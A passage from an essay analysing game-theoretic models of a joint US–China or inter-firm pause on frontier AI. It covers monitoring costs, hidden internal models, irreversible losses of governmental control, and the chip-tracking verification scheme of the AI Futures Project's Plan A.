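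Gan chose the values in the game, including the cost of monitoring, for illustration. The game also sets a low standard for deterrence. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, a follower that cheated on the first day would have about a 51 percent chance of not being caught in time. Governments in the game are indifferent to risk, so they accept that gamble if the average outcome is good enough. To reduce the chance to 10 percent, each country would have to spend 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

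The threat to restart the race can also fail to deter cheating. A race carries a 40 percent risk in the game but an 80 percent risk in the takeoff scenario. At 80 percent, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first be better off staying paused, and inspections would not deter a rival that knew this. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. If the takeoff is much safer, countries gain less from pausing, and the agreement fails almost immediately at the base cost of monitoring.

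Gan may overstate the problem by counting a follower's secret advance as successful once it passes the paused leader. A leader that waited out the full 36 months and then restarted would still finish the takeoff first, in month 39.6. The follower's brief lead would help it only if it could use that time for something decisive, such as a disarming attack.

Even when cooperation is possible, racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country would gain by pausing while the other raced. The game therefore shows when a joint pause could hold, but not how two governments that distrust each other would reach one.

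### When developers hide their best models

A developer can use a new model internally for months before outsiders see it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine how this delay affects restraint between two firms, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. While the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety, both firms face a chance λ per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Pacing means that AI advances no faster than safety.

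If α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a permanent race is not.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In a worked example between these limits, a leader with a small advantage slows to the speed of safety and lets its rival catch up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340 instead of the 0.345 it would have got by racing throughout, a loss of about 1.5 percent. If the rival switches to pacing once they are level, the formulas give the leader 0.370. The leader should therefore try the slowdown if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that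 the rival will respond. This is a good case for GRIT, but it assumes that a small lead brings a little extra profit rather than a decisive victory.

These calculations also assume that each firm always knows how capable the other's AI is. Fudenberg and Koh then let new models stay hidden for a time *L*. A firm that agrees to pace but secretly races can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out. The rival can start racing too, but it can't close the gap.

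With the same values and a constant danger of 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety, pacing yields 0.40. Cheating yields 0.345 if the rival notices at once and almost 0.417 if it takes very long to notice, and it becomes the better choice when *L* is above 0.61. If the danger is only 0.6, cheating is the better choice once *L* is above 0.09. At a danger of 1 or more, pacing can last however long the rival takes to notice. The units of time are arbitrary, but the comparison shows that secrecy does the most harm when the danger is moderate.

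Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through embedded evaluators like METR. Armstrong and colleagues find that revealing capabilities could make a race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what they later see. When rivals can respond, openness discourages cheating. An embedded evaluator could therefore do more good under an agreement with set consequences for speeding up than in an unrestricted race between close competitors.

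### What governments may soon be unable to stop

A government that answers a concession must still be able to restrain its own developers and prove that it has done so. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose that ability and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. They include continued progress in algorithms and the development or release of catastrophically dangerous models.

Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. Restraint is therefore much easier before the model exists. Afterwards, inspectors would have to watch small clusters of chips as well as giant data centres. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more harmful successor. Developers may be close to building such a model, or may already have built one, given how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic.

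Limits on training also weaken over time as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the number of chips needed by between threefold and sixtyfold each year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 1,200 after four years at the low rate, or 28 after two years at the high rate. Governments could slow this down by restricting research, and at present only a fairly small number of people can advance the most capable models. But tracking those people would achieve much less once AI could do the research.

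Waiting for a reply could make some of these problems worse. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it starts. An initiator that announced its long-term aims too early could therefore encourage hoarding. The initiator could reduce this danger by starting with an exchange of chip records.

Other obstacles are easier to remove. Barnett rates a state's refusal to accept international verification as reversible, because a later government could accept it. But that would help much less if smuggled chips or a stolen dangerous model had spread by then.

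### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance under a shared and gradually rising limit, and pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. They use those systems to work on making AI safe, and resume development in 2040.

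In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) explains how two countries that don't trust each other could keep such a deal. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones through sales records and the power use of large data centres, and move them all to sites the other side could audit. The AI Futures Project expects China to find this attractive, partly because China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

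The project estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's equations give a similar order of magnitude. Suppose two equally equipped countries pause and one hides 1.5 percent of its chips. Even if that country used all of them for capability research, it would need a little over eight years to make the progress that a full-speed programme makes in the first 12 months. If its hidden stock doubled every six months, it would need less than three years, so controlling the supply of new chips matters more than finding the last few existing ones.

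An open breakout would be much faster. If chips inside the audited sites kept doubling every six months, then after a five-year pause a country that expelled the inspectors could make the same 12 months' worth of progress in about 16 days. Its rival would know at once but have very little time to respond. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter suggests restricting the supply of chips instead of holding back algorithms, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. By Gan's reasoning, it would also keep the time to respond from shrinking, although it would leave less computing power for medicine and everything else.

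Plan A calls for a temporary agreement. Alexander points out that the START and New START treaties on nuclear arms held for a few decades before collapsing, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also weaken the agreement over time.

The plan starts with a negotiated agreement, but the United States could prepare for it alone by tracking its own chips and building the monitoring equipment. Alexander expects the equipment to take one to two years to prepare. Gan's whole takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, so a government that ordered the equipment only after the takeoff began might not have it until the most dangerous months, or later.
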